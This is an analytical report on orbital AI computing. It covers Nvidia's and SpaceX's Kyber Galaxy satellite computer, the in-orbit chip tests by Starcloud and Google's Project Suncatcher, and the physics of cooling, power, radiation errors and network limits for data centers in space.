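Most of that announcement was about computing on the ground, and the satellite was an addition to that much larger sale. SpaceXAI was also going to buy Nvidia's Vera processors for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using other software, and to expand the data centers behind Grok with Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia wrote of "gigawatts of computing capacity" there, but gave no number of satellites and no price for the orbital version.

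Musk expected the first satellite to launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit* (2026).

Nvidia and SpaceX designed the resulting computer, Kyber Galaxy, together, and Nvidia presented it at its conference in Washington on December 1. Huang was not expected to attend, according to The News International's *Nvidia takes AI computing to space with new supercomputer* (2026), which cited Reuters. Ian Buck, the vice president in charge of Nvidia's large-scale computing business, explained the product to reporters.

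Kyber Galaxy also seems to have replaced the Space-1 module. An earlier version of Nvidia's product page, *Space Computing*, listed the module, while the current version lists Kyber Galaxy in two classes, NVL72 and the much smaller NVL4. Going by Nvidia's naming system, the NVL4 should have four GPUs. It would suit companies that cannot build a satellite large enough for a full rack.

### What had to change for orbit

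Kyber Galaxy uses the same types of chips as computers on the ground. It has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors, joined by NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Nvidia puts its peak performance at 3.6 exaflops, or 3.6 billion billion calculations a second. This figure applies to NVFP4, a very low-precision number format that saves time and energy. A satellite that has to slow its chips to stay cool would fall short of that peak.

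The largest visible change is how the parts connect. According to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026), the ground rack links its chips through a structure called a spine. In the orbital version, 18 trays of processors and nine trays of switches plug into a shared circuit board called the midplane. This removes the cables between them, which saves space and leaves fewer loose parts that launch vibration could damage. Each of the 18 processor trays holds four GPUs, so the NVL4 version may be little more than one tray with its own housing.

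Buck said the computer was about a third of the size and weight of the ground rack and weighed roughly half a metric ton, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72*. In the technical post, Nvidia describes one third of the mass and volume as a target, so the final computer may be heavier.

The reduction partly addresses an objection from Matt Garman of Amazon Web Services, who had said that racks were too heavy to launch. If the ground rack weighs about 1.5 tons, the new design saves a ton. That would cut launch costs by $2.7 million per satellite at the $2,700 a kilogram that SpaceX gave for the first Falcon 9, but by only $185,000 at its Starship target of $185 a kilogram. A lighter computer is therefore most valuable while launches are expensive, though it would also let a rocket carry more satellites.

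The computer is only part of the weight SpaceX has to launch. GeekRadar notes that the targets exclude the spacecraft's own power, cooling and communications equipment. According to Nvidia's product page, Nvidia supplies the computer, and its partners supply the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch. Nvidia's comparison between the two computers is fair, because the ground rack also relies on pumps and chillers elsewhere in the building, but it does not show how heavy the satellite will be.

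The other changes, which Nvidia lists in a press release reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin NVL72 Space Computing Platform in Partnership With SpaceX*, deal with conditions in orbit. The computer has to tolerate radiation and recover from single-event upsets, in which one particle flips a bit in memory or disturbs a circuit. Recovery limits the damage, but a customer would also need to know how often the computer stops and how much work it loses each time. Nvidia also chose materials that release little gas in a vacuum, since vapor from ordinary plastics and glues can settle on nearby surfaces such as lenses and solar panels.

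The radiators unfold after launch. TechSpot points out that Nvidia has not disclosed the computer's power draw, so outsiders cannot check the 167 kilowatts implied by the rumored rack order or calculate how large the radiators must be.

Developers program Nvidia's chips with a system called CUDA, and the company says the models and tools they use on Earth will also run in orbit. This makes it easier for customers to try orbital computing and to leave it, because they can move their work back to the ground without rewriting their software.

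### Analyzing satellite data in space

Nvidia uses the name Space Computing for products in two markets with very different prospects. In the older market, computers in space process data that satellites have collected there.

Computers on satellites are useful because sending data to Earth is slow. A satellite in low orbit passes over a given ground station for only a few minutes at a time, and its cameras can take far more pictures than it can transmit. An onboard computer can skip images that show only cloud, detect wildfire smoke in another, and send a short alert with a small part of that image. Casterline (2026) writes in *NVIDIA GeoNeMo Helps Developers Build Agents to Speed Geospatial Intelligence* that turning satellite observations into something useful can currently take hours or days. For a fire crew, an answer within minutes may be worth a lot, even if each calculation costs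 many times what it would in a data center on the ground.

This market already has paying customers. Planet Labs, which runs the largest fleet of Earth-imaging satellites, uses Jetson computers on its Pelican satellites and plans to use a newer model on the next generation, called Owl. The European company EDGX sells a satellite computer with a Jetson chip that has flown in space. Firefly Aerospace's first lander sent nearly 120 gigabytes of raw data back from the Moon in 2025. On Firefly's next mission, Nvidia says, a Jetson computer will analyze images in lunar orbit so that the company does not have to send all of them to Earth.

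Processing data in space has a drawback besides the cost of the hardware, because discarded data may be useful later. GeekRadar gives the example of Φsat-2, a European Space Agency satellite that detects clouds in its own images. The agency also gives users access to the input images, since developers can learn from reprocessing them.

New Space Economy's *nvidia space computing brings accelerated ai into the space economy* (2026) also places the near-term value in this kind of work and reports that the media doubted the economics of orbital data centers. But the market is small by the standards of AI. A Jetson Orin draws tens of watts. If SpaceX put a 60-watt model on each of the roughly 10,200 Starlink satellites working in June, the modules would together draw about 0.6 megawatts, less than a twentieth of what an ordinary commercial data center draws.

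Kyber Galaxy could also serve this market, which Buck named as one of the computer's two uses. A half-ton machine is too large for most imaging satellites, so they would have to send their pictures to a separate computing satellite, probably by laser. That could be faster than waiting for a ground station, and a large model could compare images from many satellites at once. It is unclear whether there is enough of this work to fill even a hundred such computers. Many of the companies Casterline names, including Amazon Web Services, are only "exploring" Nvidia's new satellite-data software, which also runs on the ground.

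### Answering requests from the ground

Buck's other use for Kyber Galaxy, inference for people and companies on Earth, is the one that matters for Musk's plan. The data starts and ends on the ground, so processing it in orbit adds transmission instead of saving it.

Nvidia argues for this market by pointing to growing demand. The company writes in its technical post that the use of tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, has risen more than 35-fold this year. That is good evidence of growing demand for inference, but it supports building data centers on Earth as much as in orbit.

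In Nvidia's December press release, Buck spoke of expanding computing beyond Earth, while Musk promised that space would be "the most economically compelling place to put compute". Nvidia itself claimed only that orbit could add capacity without the power and cooling that data centers need on Earth. This is consistent with what Huang said in February, because a satellite can add capacity even if it loses money.

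Nobody has yet shown that such a service works at scale. Starcloud has flown test hardware, but TechSpot reports that SpaceX is the only customer Nvidia has named for Kyber Galaxy. SpaceX would own and launch the satellites and sell the computing, so its decision to buy the computers is weak evidence that anyone else will pay for that computing.

### How Nvidia gains

Nvidia's position is comfortable because its partners pay for the risky parts. Bisnow described the March products as a supply chain for companies that want orbital data centers. With Kyber Galaxy, Nvidia and SpaceX also plan to produce a reference architecture, a standard design that other space companies can build on. If several compete, Nvidia can sell to all of them without guessing which will succeed.

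Nvidia also has a competitive reason to start early. Google plans to fly its own AI chips in Project Suncatcher, and if that succeeded while Nvidia had nothing to offer, Google would have a lead in designing chips for orbit. Nvidia also backs Starcloud, so it could profit from both the startup's growth and its orders.

Selling computers for orbit would add to Nvidia's revenue mainly if electricity became the limit on AI's growth, because Nvidia could then make sales in orbit that it could not make on the ground. As long as memory chips are the limit, as Musk said in August, a Kyber Galaxy for SpaceX uses parts that Nvidia could have sold to another customer on the ground, so its total sales hardly change.

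Orbital data centers also offer Nvidia a long-run advantage. Chips in orbit burn up with their satellite, so the operator has to buy new ones to maintain its capacity, while an operator on the ground can keep its old chips running.

If the market for general AI computing in orbit failed, Nvidia would lose the money and engineering time it had put into Kyber Galaxy, and perhaps its investment in Starcloud. It would probably not be left with many unsold chips, because SpaceX expects to use the same computer on the ground. Even the rumored order for 6,000 racks would contain only 432,000 GPUs, about a fifth of what Amazon Web Services plans to install over two years. Nvidia would also still sell its small computers for imaging satellites.

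The failure would hurt Nvidia more during a severe power shortage, because its growth would then depend on how fast utilities and turbine makers could expand. Nvidia would also suffer if SpaceX borrowed so much for its satellites that it had to cut spending on data centers on the ground, for which it buys far more chips.

### How much Nvidia's involvement proves

Nvidia's work on Kyber Galaxy is fairly good evidence that the computer can be built. The company knows its own chips better than anyone, and it would risk embarrassing itself and angering a large customer if it announced a design its engineers thought impossible. But most of the published figures are still targets or peak values, and the press release includes the usual condition that Nvidia will offer features on a "when-and-if-available basis".

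It is much weaker evidence that orbital data centers will make money. Nvidia would have good reason to build Kyber Galaxy even if Huang thought a large market was unlikely, because one of its biggest customers wanted the computer and could use it on Earth. Starcloud's purchases also show little independent demand, because Nvidia backs the startup.

An order from a company that neither sells launches nor takes money from Nvidia would be more persuasive, especially a second order placed after the company's first satellites had run for a year. Planet Labs has come close with small computers, since it plans to use a newer Jetson in its next satellites. No customer can place such a repeat order for Kyber Galaxy before late 2028, even if the first one launches on time.

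## Starcloud and Google: what has been tested so far

The best evidence so far about data center chips in orbit comes from two small satellites. Starcloud, an Nvidia-backed startup, launched one in November 2025, and Google launched the other in October 2026. Both have run AI models in space. Google's project is easier to judge because its researchers also published laboratory test results for the chips and the laser links.

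### One Nvidia chip in orbit

Starcloud-1 carries a single H100, an Nvidia chip that data centers on Earth use by the thousand. A SpaceX rocket took the satellite and 17 other payloads to a mid-inclination orbit, according to the publication Payload. The satellite therefore could not test operating in the nearly constant sunlight of a dawn-dusk orbit.

The satellite ran Gemma, a small open model from Google, and in December 2025 Starcloud used the H100 to train a model in orbit, as 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026) recounts. Starcloud trained it on the works of Shakespeare with nanoGPT, a compact program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The job was very small. nanoGPT's standard Shakespeare exercise takes about three minutes on an A100, the chip before the H100, and produces a model with roughly 10 million adjustable numbers, while the largest models have at least ten thousand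 times as many.

The test showed that the H100 chip had survived the launch and could complete a training run on a satellite's power supply. The chip draws at most 700 watts, so the test used less than a kilowatt of computing power. But a fault that occurred once a week would probably not show up in a run of a few minutes. To plan a business, an operator needs to know how many hours the chip has worked and how often it has crashed or given wrong results, which short demonstrations cannot show.

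Starcloud has also used the H100 to analyze radar images from Capella Space, an Earth-observation company. Processing satellite data in space is an older market that already has paying customers.

### Starcloud-2 and the shortage of rockets

Starcloud-2 is meant to be the company's first commercial satellite, with about 8 kilowatts of power. Starcloud planned to launch it in October 2026, but as of early December there was no confirmed launch. Crusoe, a cloud computing company, expects to offer customers a limited amount of computing on the satellite from early 2027.

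Starcloud also wants to mine bitcoin on the satellite. Mining suits an experimental satellite because it needs almost no communication with the ground and loses little when the power fails. Mining would bring in some money but would not show that anyone wants to run AI in orbit.

Investors have funded Starcloud without waiting for its second satellite. In March 2026 the company raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion, in a round led by the investment firms Benchmark and EQT Ventures, according to Z potentials' *17个月估值11亿美元，一家独角兽的豪赌* (2026). Jewett's *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* (2026) reports that it raised another $250 million five months later, at a valuation of $2.3 billion. Nvidia contributed $25 million of the $250 million, so most of the money came from investors that do not sell AI chips.

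Starcloud plans four generations of satellites, the last reaching a gigawatt. Even if the company spread that gigawatt over all 88,000 satellites in its FCC application, each would need about 11 kilowatts, more than Starcloud-2 is supposed to have.

Launching Starcloud's satellites may be harder than building them. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, described the difficulty of booking launches after SpaceX retires Falcon 9 in 2028. Starship would be the obvious replacement, but SpaceX needs it for its own satellites. Starcloud has also ordered Starlink lasers for its next 25 satellites, so it depends on a competitor for both launches and communications.

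### Google's plan for 81 satellites

Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) set out the design for Google's Project Suncatcher in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, published in November 2025. They propose satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit, each carrying TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for its own data centers. Their example is a cluster of 81 satellites at an altitude of 650 kilometers, all within a kilometer of the center, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart.

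The researchers chose such a tight cluster to get faster links. In Google's data centers, each chip's connection carries hundreds of gigabits a second. A laser link between today's commercial satellites carries 1 to 100 gigabits a second in total, and the researchers estimate that Suncatcher would need about 10,000 gigabits a second. Ordinary data center equipment can reach that speed by sending 24 colors of light in one beam, but it needs about 150 times as much light as a long-distance satellite link delivers.

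Those links deliver so little because a laser beam spreads as it travels. After 5,000 kilometers, a beam from a 10-centimeter telescope is at least 190 meters wide, and the receiving telescope catches less than two millionths of a watt from a 5-watt laser. The light received varies with the inverse square of the distance, so bringing the satellites ten times closer together increases it a hundredfold.

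By this calculation, satellites 300 kilometers apart could already exchange about 10,000 gigabits a second. Flying the satellites closer together lets Google add more beams, each with its own stream of data. The space of one 10-centimeter telescope fits four beams at a distance of 1.25 kilometers and 16 at 320 meters.

Keeping 81 satellites in such a formation takes little fuel. Two satellites whose orbits are the same size take the same time to circle the Earth, even if one orbit is slightly more oval. Each satellite therefore drifts around its neighbors and returns to its starting position once per orbit without firing an engine. The Earth's bulge disturbs this pattern, but the researchers found in a simulation that a small change to the cluster's shape would reduce the drift to less than three meters a second per year for each kilometer from the center, which thrusters can easily correct.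 A satellite that loses control is a greater danger, since it could drift into others only 100 meters away.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) points out that Google gave no details of the layout or performance of the cluster's network. Even with fast links between neighboring satellites, the chips would spend much of their time during training waiting for data if it had to pass through many satellites to cross the cluster.

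Google concluded that computing in space was "not precluded by fundamental physics or insurmountable economic barriers", as quoted in Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025). Google's paper supports this modest conclusion, which means only that nobody has found a reason why the idea must fail.

### Google's chips in a proton beam

Google's researchers ran the most informative test on the ground, at a nuclear laboratory of the University of California, Davis. They put a Trillium TPU and its host computer in a beam of protons, which make up much of the radiation in low orbit. The chip ran memory tests, calculations and a language model during the exposure.

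The researchers estimated that a chip shielded by the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum would absorb about 150 rads of radiation a year in Suncatcher's orbit, or 750 over a five-year mission. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, nearly three times the five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose they tried, and the accumulated radiation caused no permanent failure.

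Temporary errors were more common. About once every 17 rads, a particle changed the result of a calculation without setting off a warning. At 150 rads a year, each chip would have one of these silent errors about every six weeks. Memory errors that the chip detected but could not correct occurred about once every 44 rads, or three to four times a year. The host computer would crash roughly every 17 months.

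These rates look harmless for inference. If a chip answers one request a second, radiation would silently affect about one answer in three million, far fewer than a language model gets wrong by itself. Training is much more exposed because many chips work on one model. With 10,000 chips, a silent error would occur about every six minutes and a detected memory error about every 15 minutes. Some of the silent errors would do no damage and software could catch others, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues left open how well that would work.

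The test is an imperfect substitute for five years in space. At its strongest setting, the beam delivered the five-year dose in 45 seconds, so the chip did not go through years of heating and cooling. Chips in orbit are also exposed to particles heavier than protons. These are rarer but can do more harm. The result is good news for Google, but only one chip received the full 15,000 rads, which is too few to estimate a failure rate for a fleet.

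### The laser link on a bench

Google's researchers also built a short laser link from off-the-shelf parts. It carried 800 gigabits a second in each direction through open air, eight times as much as the fastest commercial satellite links but about a twelfth of what the researchers want from a single beam. They plan to reach full speed by adding more colors of light, as data centers already do, so the gap is probably not a serious obstacle.

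Aiming the beam will be harder in orbit than in a laboratory, where both ends stay still. A five-kilometer link would have to be aimed to within about five millimeters at the far end. Commercial satellites already point their lasers this precisely over much longer distances, but they have not held several such links at once inside a cluster of satellites that constantly move around one another.

### A haiku from orbit

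Google's first satellite, built with Planet Labs, launched on October 1, 2026, aboard a SpaceX Falcon 9 that carried more than 100 other spacecraft. *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026) describes it as the size of a fridge. It has four TPUs, which had to withstand vibration and up to 10 times the force of gravity during launch, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026).

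After about three weeks of checks, engineers asked the satellite's copy of Gemma 4 for a haiku from the point of view of a TPU in orbit. The poem came back as the satellite passed over the Norwegian islands of Svalbard. In *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (2026), Google's Travis Beals called the poem the first AI response from a data center class TPU in orbit. Starcloud had run an earlier version of Gemma in orbit almost a year before, but on an H100 rather than a TPU.

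The satellite generates at most 1 kilowatt and can use only one of its four chips at a time, for about 20 minutes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*, attributed this to limited power, and a member of the Gemma team said the model had run on stored solar energy. 新智元 attributed the 20-minute limit to cooling. Both explanations may be right, since power could limit how many chips run at once and heat could limit how long they run. During a 20-minute run, a satellite's metal can absorb much of the heat and release it later, but a chip that runs all day needs radiators large enough to shed heat as fast as the chip produces it.

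Google is testing its chips in orbit before it tests a link between satellites. In November 2025 it planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027, which Planet described as flying in tandem with a fast link between them. Instead, Google launched a single satellite first, several months ahead of that schedule. If the chips cope with the heat and radiation, it plans to launch a linked pair with more power in 2027, so the link test may come later than first planned.

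The rideshare flight gave SpaceX a small part in Suncatcher. Blue Origin has the first large launch, in 2029, so further delays to New Glenn could hold up Google too.

### From one kilowatt to a gigawatt

The table's figure for SpaceX's AI1, 167 kilowatts, is inferred from the unconfirmed order for 6,000 racks. Google's researchers estimated the Starlink satellite's power.

| Satellite or building | Power | Number needed for a gigawatt |
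|---|---|---|
| Google's prototype, in orbit | 1 kilowatt | 1,000,000 |
| Starcloud-2, planned | 8 kilowatts | 125,000 |
| Starlink V2 Mini, in orbit, for internet service | 28 kilowatts | 36,000 |
| AI1, planned | 167 kilowatts | 6,000 |
| Ordinary data center in Ashburn, Virginia | 13 megawatts | 77 |

AI1 would have 167 times the power of Google's prototype, and it would have to use that power continuously. SpaceX already mass-produces Starlink satellites with about a sixth of AI1's power, so larger solar panels are a smaller step for it than for Google or Starcloud, but none of the three companies has run a full rack of AI chips in a vacuum.

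In late 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, predicted that building data centers in space would be normal in about a decade. His timeline is close to the early end of Jeff Bezos's range and much later than Elon Musk's. It also fits with Google researchers' view that launch prices could fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s. If "normal" means at least one gigawatt by the end of 2035, Google would have to double its computing power in orbit about every five and a half months, starting from the one kilowatt it has now.

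### Endurance, cooperation and customers

Starcloud-1 has been in orbit for 13 months, and Google's prototype for two. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume a working life of five years and consider spare chips the simplest substitute for repairs. To decide how many spares to launch, an operator needs failure rates from many chips that have run hot for years. If Google and Starcloud start launching larger satellites in 2027, operators cannot have the first such figures before the end of the decade.

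Cooperation between satellites is even less tested, because neither company has yet split an AI job between two of them. Google's pair should provide the first good test of the lasers and of close formation flying, though a limited one, since two satellites have only one link to maintain and an 81-satellite cluster has hundreds of possible links. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) argues that the software will have to change too, to account for the satellites' physical condition and position. An operator on the ground can assume that power and cooling are available, but software in orbit might have to move a job because one satellite is overheating or has lost contact with its neighbor.

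A busy cluster would also need a faster connection to the ground. Radio is enough for a pilot project, but Google's researchers expect to need lasers later, and air turbulence can disrupt the beams. They cite a record of 200 gigabits a second, which a NASA mission set in 2023. Chatbot answers are short and would use little of that capacity, but moving the huge data sets used in training could take far longer.

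Engineering tests cannot show whether customers will pay for computing in orbit. Writing a haiku or imitating Shakespeare costs almost nothing on the ground, and Capella's radar images already come from space, so these uses are weak evidence of demand for ordinary AI work in orbit. Crusoe's planned service would be a better test if its customers pay full price for such work and renew their contracts. Google can begin without outside customers by sending its own requests to its satellites. That makes it easier for Google to keep going through the early years, but a busy Suncatcher cluster would not prove that computing in orbit makes money.

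## Heat, power and radiation: what the physics demands

Google's first satellite can run one of its four AI chips for about 20 minutes at a time. A commercial satellite would have to run dozens of chips continuously and shed their heat as fast as they produce it. The physics only partly supports Elon Musk's suggestion that this is easy because space is so cold.

### How much heat a radiator sheds

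Every warm surface gives off infrared light. The power that leaves it this way is

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the radiated power in watts. ε is the emissivity, which is 1 for a perfect emitter and reaches about 0.9 for good radiator coatings. σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. A is the emitting area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, a radiator that is 10 percent hotter in kelvins sheds 46 percent more heat.

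The cold of space matters less than Musk implied. By the same formula, a background at three kelvins radiates about five millionths of a watt per square meter, and a background at 30 kelvins would also radiate almost nothing.

The often-quoted figure of 1,200 square meters of radiator per megawatt at 20 °C (293 K) is correct for an ideal panel that radiates from both faces. A perfect emitter at that temperature gives off 418 watts per square meter from each face, or 836 from both, so a megawatt needs 1,196 square meters. An emissivity of 0.9 raises the area to about 1,330 square meters, and a panel that radiates from only one face needs twice as much.

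SpaceX's satellites would be smaller than that and could run warmer. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) describes a plan for a million satellites generating 120 gigawatts in total. Each would generate 120 kilowatts, less than the 167 kilowatts that the unconfirmed rack order would imply. At 60 °C and an emissivity of 0.9, each square meter of panel radiates 1,255 watts from its two faces, so each satellite would need about 96 square meters, a square just under 10 meters on a side. *AsterMind V1* (2026) cites a similar estimate for a cooler panel, 4 square meters for 4 kilowatts at 45 °C.

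The 96-square-meter figure leaves out the heat that the radiator absorbs. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) subtracts this heat from what each square meter emits. He assumes that the radiator absorbs 150 watts per square meter, equal to 11 percent of full sunlight, which would raise the required area to about 126 square meters.

Keeping the panel edge-on to the Sun avoids most of this increase, because the panel then absorbs mainly the Earth's infrared glow. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) puts this heat at about 34 watts per square meter at an altitude of 600 kilometers. The satellite would then need only 101 square meters.

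Sceptics point to the International Space Station, whose radiators shed 70 kilowatts from 422 square meters. A commentary on SpaceWar calculated that one AI rack would need 723 square meters at that rate. The station's radiators shed less heat than theory suggests mostly because they run cold, though the commentary blamed structure, plumbing and orientation. According to Forethought, coolant leaves the radiators at about −40 °C. At 60 °C the same surface would shed about four times as much heat, and the rack would need roughly 170 square meters.

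### Why hotter radiators save less than they seem to

The table applies the formula to a 120-kilowatt satellite, with an emissivity of 0.9, two emitting faces and no absorbed heat.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square meter of panel | Panel area |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 752 watts | 160 square meters |
| 40 °C | 980 watts | 123 square meters |
| 60 °C | 1,255 watts | 96 square meters |
| 80 °C | 1,585 watts | 76 square meters |
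| 97 °C | 1,913 watts | 63 square meters |

The last row corresponds to Musk's claim, cited in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, that AI chips are designed to operate at 370 kelvins (97 °C). A radiator that hot would need a third less area than one at 60 °C.

But a chip is always hotter than its radiator, because heat flows only from hot to cold and the temperature drops at every step from the chip through its package, a metal plate and the coolant to the radiator. Forethought writes that modern chips slow down at around 83 to 85 °C and that the coolant usually runs 15 to 25 degrees below the chip, which limits the coolant to perhaps 40 to 60 °C. Gaalema and colleagues allow Nvidia's Rubin chip to reach 105 °C but expect a larger drop between chip and coolant, so they also limit the coolant to 60 °C. If Musk's 370 kelvins is the temperature of the chip, the radiator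 has to be much cooler.

Chips also use more electricity when they run hot, because they leak more current and need a higher voltage. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that raising the coolant from 35 to 60 °C would increase the energy needed for each token by about 34 percent. The hotter radiator needs 27 percent less area per watt, but it would have to shed more heat, so for the same amount of AI work it would be only about 2 percent smaller. The solar panels would have to be a third larger. These estimates extrapolate from one published operating point for the chip, so the real trade-off could be somewhat better or worse. Still, an operator has little reason to run the radiators as hot as the chips can tolerate.

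A satellite whose radiators are too small has to slow its chips or stop them. *AI Infrastructure in Space* reports that heat and energy limited how much computing capacity engineers could use on BUPT-1, a satellite of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. In another test in orbit, overheating interrupted a model that works with images and text, and the software had to recover its unfinished work.

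Weight is more uncertain than area. The station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so shedding 120 kilowatts would take 9.2 tons of radiator. Turyshev assumes 100 watts per kilogram, or 1.2 tons. Forethought expects about 175, or 0.7 tons, from carbon-fiber panels that nobody has yet flown at this scale. NASA's ground tests of carbon-composite hardware suggest about 90 watts per kilogram, so Turyshev's assumption looks reasonable and Forethought's somewhat optimistic.

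A larger radiator is also more likely to be hit by meteoroids and debris. In Turyshev's model, the chance that a radiator is never punctured falls exponentially with its area and its years in orbit. Designers would have to divide the coolant loop into sections that can be shut off separately, and the extra valves and pipes add weight. The danger seems manageable, since Forethought found no confirmed failure caused by debris in roughly 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink service. However, an AI satellite would have more exposed radiator area than a Starlink satellite.

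### The solar panels are larger than the radiators

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume that silicon cells turn 22 percent of it into electricity and cover 90 percent of a panel, which gives 270 watts per square meter. At that rate, generating 120 kilowatts takes 445 square meters of panel.

That is enough only when the panels are new. Radiation, contamination and repeated heating and cooling wear them down, and Turyshev assumes in his main case that they end their life at 85 percent of their original output. He also assumes that wiring and power electronics waste 8 percent. To make up for both losses, the satellite has to start with about 570 square meters of panels, several times the area of its radiator.

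Better solar cells would help, but less than their laboratory figures suggest, because cells lose efficiency as they warm. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that thin silicon cells are about 20 percent efficient at 25 °C and 15.5 percent at 85 °C. The gallium arsenide cells on the newest Space Station panels are about 27 percent efficient at 87 °C but may be too expensive for mass production. The researchers prefer silicon with a thin layer of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs the light silicon uses poorly. If manufacturers can develop such cells for space, the researchers expect them to produce 363 watts per square meter, which would cut the 445 square meters to about 330.

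These areas are based on constant sunlight, which half of the satellites in SpaceX's sample layout would not have. By Turyshev's figures, each of those satellites would need about two thirds more solar panel area to run its chips while recharging its batteries. The batteries would weigh between 0.6 and 1.5 tons, depending on how deeply they discharge. They would charge and discharge about 5,500 times a year, which favors shallow discharges and therefore heavier batteries.

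Even 120 kilowatts may be too little for the computer SpaceX has chosen. Gaalema and colleagues put Rubin's maximum power at 1,800 watts, so 72 of these chips would draw about 130 kilowatts, before counting the other processors, the pumps and the lasers. Unless AI1 generates more than 120 kilowatts, SpaceX would have to run the chips below full power. Chips usually do more work per watt when they run more slowly, so this could be a sensible choice, but the satellite would do less computing than the same computer on the ground.

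### What radiation does to chips

A particle that passes through a chip leaves a trail of electric charge, which causes temporary errors like those in Google's proton test. Over the years, charge also builds up in the chip's insulating layers and degrades its transistors. Occasionally a particle triggers a short circuit called latchup, which can destroy the chip unless the satellite cuts the power at once.

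Google's estimate of 750 rads in five years assumes shielding equal to 10 millimeters of aluminum. Behind only a few millimeters, Turyshev estimates about 5,000 rads in a similar orbit, well above the 2,000 rads at which the memory of Google's chip began to behave irregularly. At 1,200 kilometers, the five-year dose would be 12,000 to 20,000 rads. Aluminum 10 millimeters thick weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so an operator could shield a half-ton computer without adding much to its weight.

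Errors in calculations are harder to prevent. Memory chips can store extra bits that let them find and repair a flipped bit. Forethought estimates that this takes about 12.5 percent more storage with ordinary error-correcting codes, and tens of percent more with codes that can survive the failure of a whole memory device. It expected only 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors per chip per year, but the rate Google measured works out to more than three, at least 30 times as many. Google's figure deserves more weight because it comes from testing an AI chip in a proton beam, although the beam only approximates conditions in orbit.

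For long jobs, software saves its progress at intervals and goes back to the last saved point after an error. Turyshev gives an approximate formula for the share of working time this costs:

lost share = c / t + R × (r + t / 2)

Here c is the time a save takes, t the interval between saves, R the error rate and r the restart time. The last term is t / 2 because an error destroys, on average, half an interval's work.

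Suppose saving a training job's progress takes 15 seconds and restarting it takes a minute. A satellite with 72 of Google's chips would have an uncorrectable memory error about every 36 hours. If it saved every half hour, it would lose less than 2 percent of its time. A job on 10,000 chips would have one about every 15 minutes and would lose about a quarter of its time even if it saved every three minutes. Neither estimate includes silent errors, which do not trigger a restart and can spoil a training run unnoticed.

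### Failures that nobody can repair

Ordinary breakdowns may cost more than radiation damage. Forethought cites a Meta cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. On the ground, technicians replaced the broken parts and training continued.

Forethought calculates from these data that about 9 percent of chips would be lost each year, or 38 percent over five years without repairs. The annual rate is between the 5 and 20 percent used earlier to test Sam Altman's argument about broken chips. On average about 80 percent of the chips would be working over the five years, so an operator would have to launch roughly a quarter more capacity to get the same total work.

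The estimate is rough. The 419 failures would come to about 17 per 100 chips a year, so Forethought apparently counts only about half of them as permanent losses. Two months of data are also weak evidence of how often chips fail in their fourth or fifth year. The lack of dust and humidity in space may reduce failures, but launch vibration and radiation could increase them.

Whole satellites can fail too. Turyshev calculates that a 10 percent yearly risk of losing a satellite would raise the cost of the computing it delivers by 27 percent over five years. The increase is 93 percent if he also values an old chip's work 20 percent less each year because newer chips do more per watt. The second figure overstates orbit's disadvantage, since chips on the ground become outdated just as fast. But an operator in orbit has to launch new panels and radiators with each new set of chips, while a company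 on the ground can reuse its building.

### Why satellites suit inference better than training

In a common training method, each rack holds a copy of the model and computes corrections to it from its own share of the data. Before the next step, all the racks average their corrections, which requires sending a huge amount of data across the data center.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites of about the same power, flying in a cube formation with laser links from each satellite to six neighbors. It finds that one half of the racks can send the other half 28,800 terabytes of data per second, while the satellites would manage about 10 terabytes per second with today's Starlink lasers.

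Training a model with a trillion parameters takes about 500,000 calculations for every byte that has to cross between satellites. Ten terabytes a second could therefore support only 5 billion billion calculations a second, compared with about 2,000 billion billion in the data center on the ground, so training in orbit would be about 400 times slower. If the satellites flew in a flat sheet with four links each, it would be about 1,800 times slower.

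Google wants links a hundred times faster than Starlink's, which by the same arithmetic would reduce the gap for the cube from a factor of 400 to about 4. The real gap would be larger, because the usual way of averaging sends the data across the middle several times. Messages might also have to pass through 30 satellites, taking about 600 microseconds instead of four. The paper describes competitive training of the largest models in orbit as optimistic even over 10 years. Training methods that exchange results less often could shorten that timeline, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention research on reducing communication, but according to the paper, the averaging step has no obvious replacement.

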